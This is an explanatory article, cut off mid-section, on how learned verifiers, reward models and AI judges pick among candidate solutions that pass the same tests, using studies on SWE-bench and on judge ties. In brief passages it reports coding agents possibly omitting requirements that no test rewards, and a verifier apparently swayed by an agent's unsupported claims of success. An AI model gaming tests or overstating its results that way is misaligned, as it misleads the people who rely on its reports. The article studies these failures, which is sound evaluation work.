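# How learned verifiers choose among AI solutions that fit the evidence equally well

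## What is a learned selector, and what counts as a tie?

A learned selector is a trained model that picks one output from several that an AI system has written for the same task. For example, a coding agent repairing a bug may write a dozen complete patches in parallel but show the user only one. Each patch is a candidate, the model that writes them is the generator, and whatever makes the final pick is the selector. Some selectors are fixed rules, such as a count of votes. A learned selector gets its standards from training data, mostly comparisons that people or other models made between pairs of answers, without anyone writing those standards down as rules. These standards matter most when several candidates fit the task's tests, examples and instructions equally well, because the standards alone then determine which candidate the user receives.

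### Many candidates, one answer

In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), the generator produces the candidate solutions and the verifier (a selector meant to judge correctness) chooses which one to return. The generator has its own metric, pass@k, which measures whether at least one of k candidates is right. A high pass@k is of little use if the selector returns a wrong candidate.

The simplest selector is majority voting, which draws several samples and returns the most common answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses it as a baseline. Majority voting needs no trained selector, but a computer must be able to tell when two answers match. This is easy for numerical answers and harder for programs, since two programs with different text may do the same thing. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026),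 AlphaCode, an early code-writing system, dealt with this by running its programs, filtering them by their behaviour and clustering those that remained. The survey traces the learned alternative to work by Cobbe and colleagues, who generated many solutions to each mathematics problem and trained a verifier to rank them.

That alternative now goes by the name best-of-N. The system draws N candidates, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, write it as

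$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the candidates, which they assume to be independent draws from the generator, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of candidate $y$ on that task. "Arg max" stands for the candidate at which the score is largest, as opposed to the score itself. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding ten to all of them changes nothing. Many things can play the part of $r$: *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) lists majority votes, reward models, verifiers and process reward models among the options.

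Yano and colleagues also separate the two jobs inside the probability of success. If a single candidate is right with probability $p$, then best-of-N returns a right one with probability

$$S_N = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}\, A_N(k)$$

The terms before $A_N(k)$ give the chance that exactly $k$ of the N candidates are right, which depends only on the generator. $A_N(k)$ is the chance that the selector picks a right one when there are $k$ of them. The formula requires a fixed set of right answers for each task, which is a reasonable assumption for competition mathematics but fails for some of the ties described below.

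### What can do the scoring

A reward model takes an instruction and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one to the other. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

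Here $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the first answer was preferred. If the first answer scores 2 points higher, it predicts about 88%. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores and has no term for correctness. A reward model therefore tracks correctness only as far as the comparisons did, and it also tracks anything else that influenced them. A selector's preference for a property means only that candidates with that property tend to get higher scores, other things being equal.

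A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of reasoning, so a system can use it before any candidate is complete. One baseline in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) keeps only the four partial solutions with the best PRM scores after each step. It reached 51.8% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Best-of-64, which uses a learned score to choose among 64 finished solutions, reached 42.4%, slightly below the 44.6% for a majority vote over 64 samples, so the gain came from pruning during the search. Pruning can also commit the system to one interpretation of a task before any solution is complete.

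An AI judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare candidates. It may assess them one at a time, in pairs, or all together. It may also look for faults without ranking anything. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) built a mathematics agent, Aletheia, around a verifier that points out flaws in ordinary language and sends the solution back for revision. Aletheia can also report failure and return no solution, which plain best-of-N cannot do.

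A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given position or partial solution. Programs that play Go and chess use value functions, and the idea has spread to other kinds of search. *LatentSift* (2026) describes a coding agent, SWE-Search, that gets a value estimate from a language model at every node of its search tree.

### Two kinds of tie

Suppose someone asks for a program that will "return the three highest scores" from a list, and supplies ten tests that use only lists without repeats. One candidate sorts the list from highest to lowest and takes the first three entries. Another removes duplicates before doing the same. Both pass all ten tests, and they would pass any further tests of this kind, because their outputs are identical on lists without repeats. For the list 90, 90, 80, 70, however, the first program returns 90, 90, 80 and the second returns 90, 80,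 70. Either might be what the person wanted. A teacher giving prizes to three pupils would want both 90s, while a designer labelling the top three levels on a chart would want only one.

The two programs form a tie, meaning two or more candidates that the explicit evidence (tests, examples, instructions) does not separate. Tied candidates will almost never have equal learned scores. The scores are typically decimal numbers, and under the continuous distributions that Yano and colleagues assume, the probability that two of them are equal is zero. Scores can still be close. In one set of 180 coding-agent runs in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an AI verifier scored 139 between 0.45 and 0.55. Best-of-N still returns the candidate with the highest score, whether the margin is 0.3 or 0.0003. Selectors also need a rule for equal scores. Those in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) treat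 scores within a billionth of each other as equal and keep the lowest-numbered attempt.

A third program starts with three zeros as its provisional top three and replaces them whenever it finds a larger score. It also passes the ten tests, provided every score in them is positive. Given −3, −1, −4, −2, it returns three zeros, which is wrong under any sensible reading of the request. This program and either of the others form a hidden-error tie, in which one candidate is wrong but the evidence does not show it. The program that keeps repeats and the one that drops them form a reading tie, in which the task allows two readings and each candidate is right under its own.

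Both kinds occur in real software tasks. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited patches that had passed the official tests of coding benchmarks. One task required the music server Navidrome to record each album's image files in a new database column. The only test that counted checked whether a folder scan picked up the file name "cover.jpg", so a patch with a hidden error passed. It never created the column and could not store what it had found. Another task introduced a flag, `is_following_end`, for a scrolling text display without defining it. The flag might mean that the view is at the end of the text, or that the view is at the end and automatic scrolling is on. The two meanings differ only when automatic scrolling is off, and the official tests checked the flag's starting value only with automatic scrolling on.

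All 30 patches that Yao and colleagues audited for the scrolling task implemented the first meaning, while the benchmark's reference solution implemented the second. A selector choosing among those patches could not have picked the second meaning, because it can choose only between meanings found in the generator's patches.

One more well-aimed test will generally expose a hidden error. A further test can also break a reading tie, but whoever writes it must first decide the right output for 90, 90, 80, 70, which was the open question. Yao and colleagues point out that one sentence defining the flag, with an example for the disputed case, would have been enough for the scrolling task.

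The line between them is not always sharp. Instructions leave out much that any competent reader would fill in, and a patch that ignores an obvious but unstated requirement is wrong. Yao and colleagues settle doubtful cases by looking at what the models did. They count a model as skipping an unstated requirement if most of its passing patches fail the relevant test. If more than half of the models skip the requirement, it counts as ambiguous; otherwise it counts as binding. They concede that models may recognise a requirement but leave it out because no test rewards it, or may all misread the task in the same way. The rule is still workable, but it measures what models usually do, which is only indirect evidence of what the wording permits.

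Some tasks are left open to more than one reading on purpose, and others by accident. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) deliberately rewrote 378 short programming tasks in three ways, making the wording ambiguous in one version, omitting requirements in another, and adding contradictory requirements in a third. Open readings also occur by accident in widely used benchmarks. One task in HumanEval, an early set of programming exercises, asks whether a second word, or some rotation of its letters, occurs inside a first word. If the second word is empty, the answer could be yes or no. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had a language model turn this task into formal specifications in two different languages. In one language, eight of ten specifications required "False" for the empty word, and in the other, all ten required "True",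 so either batch alone would have made the answer look fairly settled.

### How different selectors break the same tie

Suppose ten candidates for the three-highest-scores task pass every test, and seven keep repeats while three drop them. One possible selector draws at random from the candidates that a check has accepted, a rule that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) contrasts with picking the highest score. It would have a 70% chance of returning a program that keeps repeats, so users would get the readings in the proportions the generator produced them. A majority vote over the programs' behaviour on a list with repeats would always choose a program that keeps them. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, which may well be one of the three that drop repeats, since how often the generator produces a reading does not directly affect the choice.

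A random draw gives a useful baseline for hidden errors too. Let the check accept right candidates at a rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$. An accepted candidate is then right with probability

$$\frac{p\tau}{p\tau + (1-p)f}$$

If half of all candidates are right, and the tests pass every right one and a fifth of the wrong ones, a random pick among those that pass has a five in six chance of being right. When the tied candidates may contain hidden errors, a learned selector is worth having if it picks a right one more often than that. When they tie because they interpret the task differently, no such figure exists unless someone says which interpretation they meant.

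Programming by example had this problem long before anyone sampled programs from language models. The user supplies a few pairs of inputs and outputs, typically in a spreadsheet, and the software searches for a program that fits them. *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019) describes the usual design, in which a ranking function gives every program a number and the system returns the top-ranked program consistent with all the examples. With few examples, many programs that behave differently may be consistent. Rankers, some hand-built and some learned from past data, tend to favour short and simple programs, and *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems* (2023) warns that this can produce a program that does something the user did not intend. In the running example, the Python code `sorted(s, reverse=True)[:3]` keeps repeats, and dropping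 them takes five more characters, to wrap the list in `set()`. A ranker that favours short programs would therefore keep repeats, regardless of whether the task involved prizes or charts.

### Underspecification

In machine learning, this kind of problem is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the solution to a problem underspecified when many distinct solutions solve it equally well. Their simplest example is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The equation $a + b = 10$, for instance, has infinitely many solutions, and nothing in it favours 5 and 5 over 9 and 1.

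D'Amour and colleagues apply the idea to the whole procedure that turns training data into a predictor. Such a procedure normally ends with a check on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the predictors the procedure could return, and its subset $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains those whose expected error is close to the lowest available. If $\mathcal{F}^*$ has many members, the check cannot distinguish between them, and the procedure returns an arbitrary one. This would be harmless if they all behaved alike elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether they do, using models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied details that should not matter, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, and ran the resulting predictors through stress tests, which are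 inputs designed to probe one particular aspect of behaviour. In every application, predictors that performed equally well on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests. A simple mismatch between the training data and the real world cannot fully explain this, because the predictors differed from one another instead of all getting worse together.

If nearly every bird in a set of photographs appears against greenery, a model can label the photographs by the shape of the bird or by the background, with much the same accuracy on similar photographs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) treats the two as different understandings of the task, an idea close to that of a reading. Choosing between them requires knowing that the label refers to the animal. The data don't contain that information, and measuring accuracy on more data of the same kind cannot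 supply it.

The candidates that pass every test correspond to $\mathcal{F}^*$, the tests to the held-out data, and the list 90, 90, 80, 70 to a stress test. The comparison is loose, though. Held-out data are a random sample and support a statistical claim about average error, whereas ten hand-written tests are not a random sample and don't support such a claim. In D'Amour and colleagues' cases, the procedure could usually have returned a better predictor, so the comparison fits hidden errors well but reading ties badly. The choice they describe is also arbitrary, since another seed might have produced another predictor, but a learned selector's choice need not be. If it scores programs that drop repeats a little higher, it will tend to do so on every task of that type, for every user.

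The idea applies directly to the selector, since a reward model is itself a trained predictor. Two reward models could agree equally well with held-out human comparisons and still pick different programs here, if few of those comparisons depended on repeated values. D'Amour and colleagues did not study reward models, but nothing in their argument excludes them.

### Combining the evidence with a learned score

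Most practical systems have both explicit evidence and a learned score, and must combine them. One way is a strict order, which ranks candidates by the evidence first and uses the learned score only to break ties. Another is a weighted sum, which combines both into a single number.

The results differ in this example, which uses invented figures. The three programs are the same as before, but one of the ten tests now contains negative scores, so the program that starts from zeros fails it. A learned selector scores each program between 0 and 1 and gives the faulty one the highest score, perhaps because its comments are tidy. The weighted sum gives the share of tests passed a weight of 0.8 and the learned score a weight of 0.2.

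| Program | Share of tests passed | Learned score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps repeats | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Drops repeats | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Starts from zeros | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

A strict order discards the faulty program and returns the one that drops repeats, but the weighted sum returns the faulty one, even though the tests carry four times the weight of the learned score. With ten tests, one failure lowers the sum by $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, and a lead of more than 0.4 in the learned score makes up for it. With a hundred tests, a lead of more than 0.04 is enough. If there are $m$ tests and the share passed has weight $w$, no learned score can make up for a failed test once $w$ exceeds $m/(m+1)$, which is about 0.91 for ten tests.

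The rules choose the same program from the two that pass everything. Equal evidence adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out, so the learned score selects the program that drops repeats under either rule, whatever the weights.

Both arrangements are in use. Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement, from May 2025, says its best coding results came from sampling several attempts, discarding patches that broke the visible tests in the repository, and only then using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score on a standard set of software issues from 72.5% to 79.4%, though it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from the scoring model and how much from the filter. The judge in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) also receives only candidates that have passed a verifier. It sorts them into tiers and may declare a tie, which gives the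 tied candidates equal scores.

Benchmarks have to make the same decision when they grade. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a collection of professional tasks, uses both patterns in a single manufacturing task. A toolpath must pass a collision check before it earns any points for its shape, and those points are a weighted sum. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example above come from *ProjDevBench* (2026), which applies them to the result of running a project and to a code review done partly by a language model.

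How much each part influences a weighted sum depends on the range of its scores as well as its weight. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward model's score to the results of checks on facts and on explicit constraints, such as a length limit, with every weight set to 1. The checks return values between 0 and 1. A reward model whose scores ranged over several points would outweigh them, and one whose scores differed by hundredths would matter only when the check results were nearly equal. The combination still chose better answers from sets of 32 than the reward model alone, so a weighted sum can improve on using no explicit evidence.

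Tao and colleagues combine a rule-based check and a reward model's score into a single number that can give the check strict priority. They rescale the reward model's scores to between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ for answers that fail the check, and to between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$ for answers that pass. If $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1, the ranges do not overlap, so every passing answer scores higher than every failing one. With larger values they overlap, and the learned score can outweigh the check. Tao and colleagues use these numbers as rewards in training, but the same arithmetic applies to selection.

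A strict order works well only if the evidence ranked first is reliable. Tao and colleagues tested one rule-based checker on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose solutions are hard to check. It accepted 0.3% of the wrong answers, but only 10.1% of the right ones. If this checker came first in a strict order, it would reject about nine in ten right answers before the learned score was used. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 91.7% of the right answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. Software tests can also reject correct solutions, though the problem is milder. ByteDance's coding agent filters patches with a project's existing tests before a second agent selects one. ByteDance notes that a correct patch may fail some of these tests, because the tests themselves sometimes need changing. If no patch passes, the agent keeps them all and the selector chooses among them.

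## How often do tests and scores fail to separate the candidates?

Ties are common. Tests exercise only part of a program's behaviour, so different patches can get the same results, and answers scored by AI judges tie because the judges keep giving the same few marks.

### What generated tests can tell apart

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a coding agent and ran it 26 times on each of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to check whether a patch is right. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the issues. For 64.4% of them, at least one of the 26 attempts was right, so a perfect selector would have nearly doubled the agent's score.

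A selector has no access to the hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to write new tests, ten to a script. Their test-based selector kept the patches that did best on the project's existing tests, then counted how many new tests each one passed. On a subset of the issues, they compared how the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches did on the new tests. For most of these issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave the two kinds of patch different results, which is at most one test in a script of ten.

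Many of the tests passed on the original faulty program, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed even on the benchmark's own solution, mostly because of bugs in the tests. On a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones. Jain and colleagues call these tests toxic.

Agents have improved a great deal since these early 2025 results, but the tests they write still contain many errors. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches, about a third of them correct, for 619 tasks. They then ran test suites written by twelve recent coding-agent set-ups on these patches. A suite fully succeeded on a task if it failed on the faulty program, passed on the reference solution, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one. The best set-up, built on GPT-5.6-sol, achieved this on 9.21% of tasks.

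That standard is severe because a task has about 133 patches on average, one misjudged patch is enough to fail it, and Lu and colleagues had already removed the easiest tasks. The averages per patch are more useful for judging selection. GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected 88.57% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.8's suites rejected 74.12% of incorrect patches and accepted 76.47% of correct ones. A stricter suite leaves fewer candidates tied, but it may do so by rejecting correct ones, and when a task can be read in two ways, it may reject every patch that follows one of the readings.

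One of the tasks comes from the web server Caddy, which failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several network addresses. The GPT-5.6-sol suite did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not. As a result, it accepted a patch that the benchmark counts as wrong and rejected one that it counts as right. The issue specifies neither behaviour, so each set of tests reflects one interpretation of it on these two points.

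### Patches that pass the same tests and behave differently

Tests written by human developers leave gaps too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and generated further tests to expose differences in behavior between each patch and the reference solution. On average, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference. Running all of the developers' tests, including those the benchmark doesn't use, would have missed 82.7% of these. A difference suggests an error but doesn't prove one, since the reference is only one developer's solution. Some of these patches do contain errors, but others may follow a different reading of the issue.

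*Probe to Generate* (2026) deliberately altered programs and checked whether the existing tests detected the changes. For 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one altered version passed every test. Simple mechanical edits passed on 10.0% of tasks and edits by a language model on 76.0%. Often no test input reached the conditional branches in the repaired code. An agent might never write most of the variants behind the 77%, so the 29.6% is closer to what a selector would encounter in practice.

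### Adding a learned score to a count of tests

Jain and colleagues also trained a learned verifier, a language model that receives the issue, the full record of the agent's run (its thoughts, its commands and their output) and the final patch, and answers YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. These scores rarely tie, but the verifier selected patches no better than the tests did. With more attempts to choose from, the share of issues solved levelled off at 43.7% using the tests and 42.8% using the verifier.

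A hybrid of the two reached 51.0%. For patch $k$ it computes

$$s_k^{H} = \mathrm{Top}_n\big(s_k^{EF}\big) + s_k^{EB}$$

where $s_k^{EB}$ is the number of new tests passed (EB stands for "execution-based") and $s_k^{EF}$ is the learned score ("execution-free"). $\mathrm{Top}_n$ leaves the learned score unchanged if it is among the $n$ highest and otherwise replaces it with minus infinity, which rules the patch out. In the following example, with invented figures, $n$ is 3.

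| Patch | Tests passed | Learned score | Plain sum | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.30 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| B | 8 | 0.85 | 8.85 | 8.85 |
| C | 7 | 0.95 | 7.95 | 7.95 |
| D | 9 | 0.10 | 9.10 | ruled out |

The test count is a whole number and the learned score lies between 0 and 1, so a high learned score cannot make up for a failed test. Patch C ranks below A despite its learned score of 0.95. Among the patches that survive the filter, the formula therefore ranks by test count and uses the learned score only to break ties, here between A and B. The learned score has a stronger effect in the filter, which removes patches before their test counts are compared. It excluded patch D, which passed the most tests and would have had the highest sum.

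Without the filter, the hybrid raised the share of issues solved from 43.7% to 49.8%, a gain of about 30 issues out of 500. The plain sum can change the outcome only among patches with equal test counts, so this gain is a fair estimate of how much informed tie-breaking helped here. The filter added another 1.2 points, or six issues. Jain and colleagues suggest that it limits the damage from toxic tests, because it may already have excluded a wrong patch that such tests favour.

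### What the learned verifier relied on

Jain and colleagues argue that their learned verifier relies on cues such as the agent's thoughts when it should be assessing the patch. To investigate, they trained more verifiers with parts of the input left out. One that received only the patch solved 37.6% of the issues, 26 issues fewer than the full version, which solved 42.8%. Accuracy at labelling single attempts as right or wrong fell less, from 71.82% to 68.01%.

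A third verifier solved 41.4%. The experiment left out parts of the verifiers' input, so this one probably received the run without the agent's thoughts. In that case, the thoughts added only 1.4 points. If it instead received only the thoughts, they helped more than the code did.

Under either interpretation, these figures show that the record of a run helps to predict success, but not that the verifier rewards style. The record includes the output of commands and tests, which is evidence about the patch, as is an agent's remark that something still fails. Each figure comes from a separately trained model, so the comparison measures how much useful information each input contains, not how the full verifier weighs its inputs.

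Jain and colleagues also examined a case in which the verifier answered YES to a wrong patch for the mathematics library SymPy. They measured attention, which is how strongly a model's internal computation draws on each part of its input. In the two passages with the most attention, the agent declared success, for instance by listing edge cases as handled. This suggests that such claims may influence the verifier, but it is only one example, and a passage can attract attention without changing the answer. A direct test would be to rewrite the agent's claims, keep the patch the same and see whether the score changes.

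### Selection on the same benchmark since 2025

The scores above were high for an openly available model in April 2025 and are now well out of date. By December of that year, *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) had used a learned verifier to choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, raising its score from 67.0% to 74.6%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) generated eight patches per issue with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, discarded those that AI critics rejected and compared the rest in pairs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) chose among three patches, each from a different model.

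Selectors are easier to compare across these systems by their share of the possible gain, which is their improvement over a single attempt divided by the improvement a perfect selector would have made.

| Selection on SWE-bench Verified | Single attempt | Selected | Perfect selector | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 26 candidates | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
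| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, 8 candidates | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Kwok and colleagues, 3 candidates | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The low share in the last row may be partly due to the mixed pool, and the selector there was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than some of the models whose solutions it judged. In the system built on GPT-5.4 nano, selection explains few of the remaining failures, since 89% of the issues it failed to solve had no correct patch among the eight candidates.

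Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that generating more candidates cannot by itself make a right one recognisable. They consider a task with $M$ possible answers, one of which has been secretly chosen to be wrong. If the generator draws all $M$ equally often whichever one is wrong, then no number of samples can show which it is, and the selector needs information from another source. In an experiment with a fixed set of patches by Qwen3.6-27B, they gave the judge access to the code repository, and its share of the possible gain rose from 24% to 40%. *Dockerless* (2026) builds this access into the verifier, which explores the repository with tools before it scores a patch. Earlier learned verifiers for software patches worked from a fixed prompt.

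### When a judge gives the same mark twice

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and four answers to each prompt from versions of the Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. The two answers tied in 66.5% of pairs for the same prompt, and at least two answers shared the top score in 99% of cases. The reference scores that stood for true quality tied in only 16.1% of pairs.

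When answers tie for the top score, the system picks one at random. The judge can still help by giving weaker answers lower scores, but here it didn't help much. It achieved 21.0% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved, and it found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% by chance.

Ties weaken a judge even if its other verdicts are good. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measure a judge's edge over a coin toss as

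$$\hat{\sigma} = (1-\tau)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the share of right–wrong pairs on which it ties and $a$ is its accuracy on the rest. A judge that is right 80% of the time when it decides, but ties on two pairs in three, has an edge of 0.1. That is no better than a judge that always decides and is right 60% of the time. By their analysis, the chance that a majority of $r$ independent votes gets a pair wrong is at most $e^{-2r\hat{\sigma}^2}$. To bring this limit down to 5% takes about 150 votes with an edge of 0.1, but only 17 with an edge of 0.3. Repeated votes by one model are seldom fully independent, so the real cost is likely to be higher.

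### Why a reasonable correlation can hide poor choices

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its marks with reference scores over a whole dataset. In Landesberg's study, this correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5, which many teams would accept. But it reflects both how well the judge can tell which prompts tend to get good answers and how well it can tell which answer to a given prompt is best. Only the second ability matters for choosing among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg isolated it by subtracting each prompt's average mark and average reference score from the individual values, and this within-prompt correlation was 0.27.

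In an invented example, two answers to an easy question deserve 0.9 and 0.8, and the judge gives them 80 and 90. Two answers to a hard question deserve 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge gives them 20 and 30. The correlation across all four answers is about 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse answer both times. In the real data, differences between prompts also account for most of the variance, 74% in GPT-5's marks and 81% in the reference scores.

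The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the global correlation rose to 0.82 and the captured share of the possible gain rose to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five judges captured from 18.6% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 69.4% (GPT-5.2) of the possible gain, so 21.0% is not a general limit.

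Coarse marks are only part of the cause. Landesberg rounded the marks to 20 levels and little changed, but this is weak evidence because the judge was already using about 20 levels. Stronger evidence comes from a trial in which averaging five marks per answer cut ties for the top place from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In the main study, when GPT-5 gave two answers different marks, it ordered them correctly only 67.6% of the time.

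### Finer scores and direct comparisons

Kwok and colleagues get a finer score from a single marking. A language model acting as a judge computes a probability for every possible mark before it prints one. Normally it prints the most probable mark, but their method averages all the marks, weighted by probability. Suppose one solution gets 60% on a mark of 5 and 40% on a 4, and another gets 90% on a 5 and 10% on a 4. A normal judge would give both a 5, while their method would give the first 4.6 and the second 4.9.

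On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, printed marks tied in 26.7% of comparisons, or 5.5% after averaging 16 repeats, while weighted scores never tied. Kwok and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the same right and wrong attempt 100 times. With printed marks from 1 to 5, the right attempt came out ahead 12 times and the two tied 88 times. With weighted scores on the same scale, the right attempt came out ahead 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have put the right attempt ahead about 56 times, so the weighted scores did contain extra information. But they also put the wrong attempt ahead in almost a third of trials, which the printed marks never did, and a single weighted score doesn't show which trials those were.

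Another remedy is to show the judge two answers at once and ask which is better. Landesberg tried both formats with GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs. Separate marks tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and direct comparison tied on 3.9%. Direct comparison also raised the captured share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%, though some pairs were very easy, which inflates both shares. GPT-5 could often tell apart answers that it had marked equally. On 3,662 pairs where the separate marks had tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison agreed with the reference on 78.5% of the pairs it decided.

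Pairwise comparison does not always keep this advantage in larger sets. When Landesberg had judges choose among four answers by comparing all six pairs, they did worse than when they scored each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain instead of 26.2%, and GPT-5 captured 68.6% instead of 79.8%. The samples were small (100 and 40 prompts). Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that pairwise comparison did better on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems. As the pool grew from two candidates to eight, ties for the top critic score rose from 56% to 93%, and selection by critic scores alone captured a shrinking share of the gain, while pairwise comparison still captured 77% to 80%. Which format works better evidently depends on the task and the judge.

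Direct comparison can also produce ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare the relevance of texts to a search query in both orders, and counted a tie when swapping the order reversed the verdict. Depending on the model, this happened in about 24% to over 45% of comparisons. A system that asks in only one order would record a winner in these cases. When both orders gave the same verdict, every model was right more than 85% of the time.

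### Marks near the ceiling in mathematics

A judge can also fail to separate candidates by giving nearly all of them high marks. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, asked AI judges to mark solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, of which four were correct and five wrong. Two judges from the GPT-OSS family spread their marks across the scale. Two from the Qwen3 family mostly gave marks close to 10, and more than half of the wrong solutions scored above the average for their problem.

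Son and colleagues had every judge mark each solution 64 times and averaged the results, so the ceiling did not make the final scores identical. Its effect appears at the top of the ranking. The larger Qwen3 judge placed 80.02% of the correct solutions in its top five, more than any other judge, but its first choice was correct for only 62.59% of problems. The first choice of GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, was correct for 72.13%. When a judge gives many solutions high marks, those solutions may include most of the correct ones, but the marks don't indicate which to use. However, two model families are too few to separate the effect of the ceiling from other differences between them.

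Son and colleagues then studied 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had marked above average. One fault they found was "unjustified interpretation", in which a solution adopts one of several plausible readings of the problem without saying so. One solution assumed that the edges of a "strong Bruhat graph", a diagram used in algebra, come only from a special class of reflections, and did not defend the choice. A judge that gives such a solution a high mark also accepts its reading of the problem, even if the judge's critique never mentions it.

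Their own method collects new evidence instead of refining the scores. It gives a candidate solution to a model as a worked example, asks the model to solve related problems with known answers, and scores the candidate by how often the model succeeds. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the share of problems with a correct top-ranked solution from 67.21% to 76.27%. The method needs related problems of the right difficulty. On an easier set of contest problems, where the model often succeeded regardless of the example, ordinary judging worked better.

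### Equal selection accuracy, different verifiers

Shum and colleagues argue that selection accuracy alone cannot show how good a verifier is. They compared two learned verifiers that improved a coding agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when choosing among its attempts. But when they used each verifier as the reward for training an agent, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

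Best-of-N tests only the top of the ranking, so Shum and colleagues also measure AUC and calibration. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A verifier is well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the attempts it scores 0.9 are right. Compared with the other verifier, the one that worked in training had an AUC 0.095 higher and about a third of the calibration error.

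These measures matter in training because the reward affects every attempt, including the poor ones, but they are less informative about selection. Shum and colleagues compute AUC over attempts at all issues together, so a verifier can raise its AUC by recognising which issues are easy, much as Landesberg's judge did with prompts. That would help explain how two verifiers could differ so much on AUC and still select about equally well.

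Selection accuracy also doesn't measure which patch a verifier chooses when several pass. Shum and colleagues note that tests cannot distinguish between two successful attempts, and they give this as a reason to use a learned score. But the benchmark's hidden tests have the same limitation, and any patch that passes them counts as correct. When several patches pass, two verifiers could regularly choose ones that behave differently and still be credited with solving the same issues.

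## What do Go and chess programs do when many moves win?

When a Go or chess program is well ahead, many of its legal moves still win. The rules count all wins equally, much as a benchmark's hidden tests do with passing patches, so the program's choice among winning moves depends on its learned preferences. Games are convenient for studying this because a computer can check a choice by playing on to the end.

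In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and capture stones by surrounding them. When play ends, each player scores a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround, and the second player also gets a fixed bonus, typically 7.5 points. The player with more points wins, and the size of the margin doesn't matter.

### How the programs choose a move

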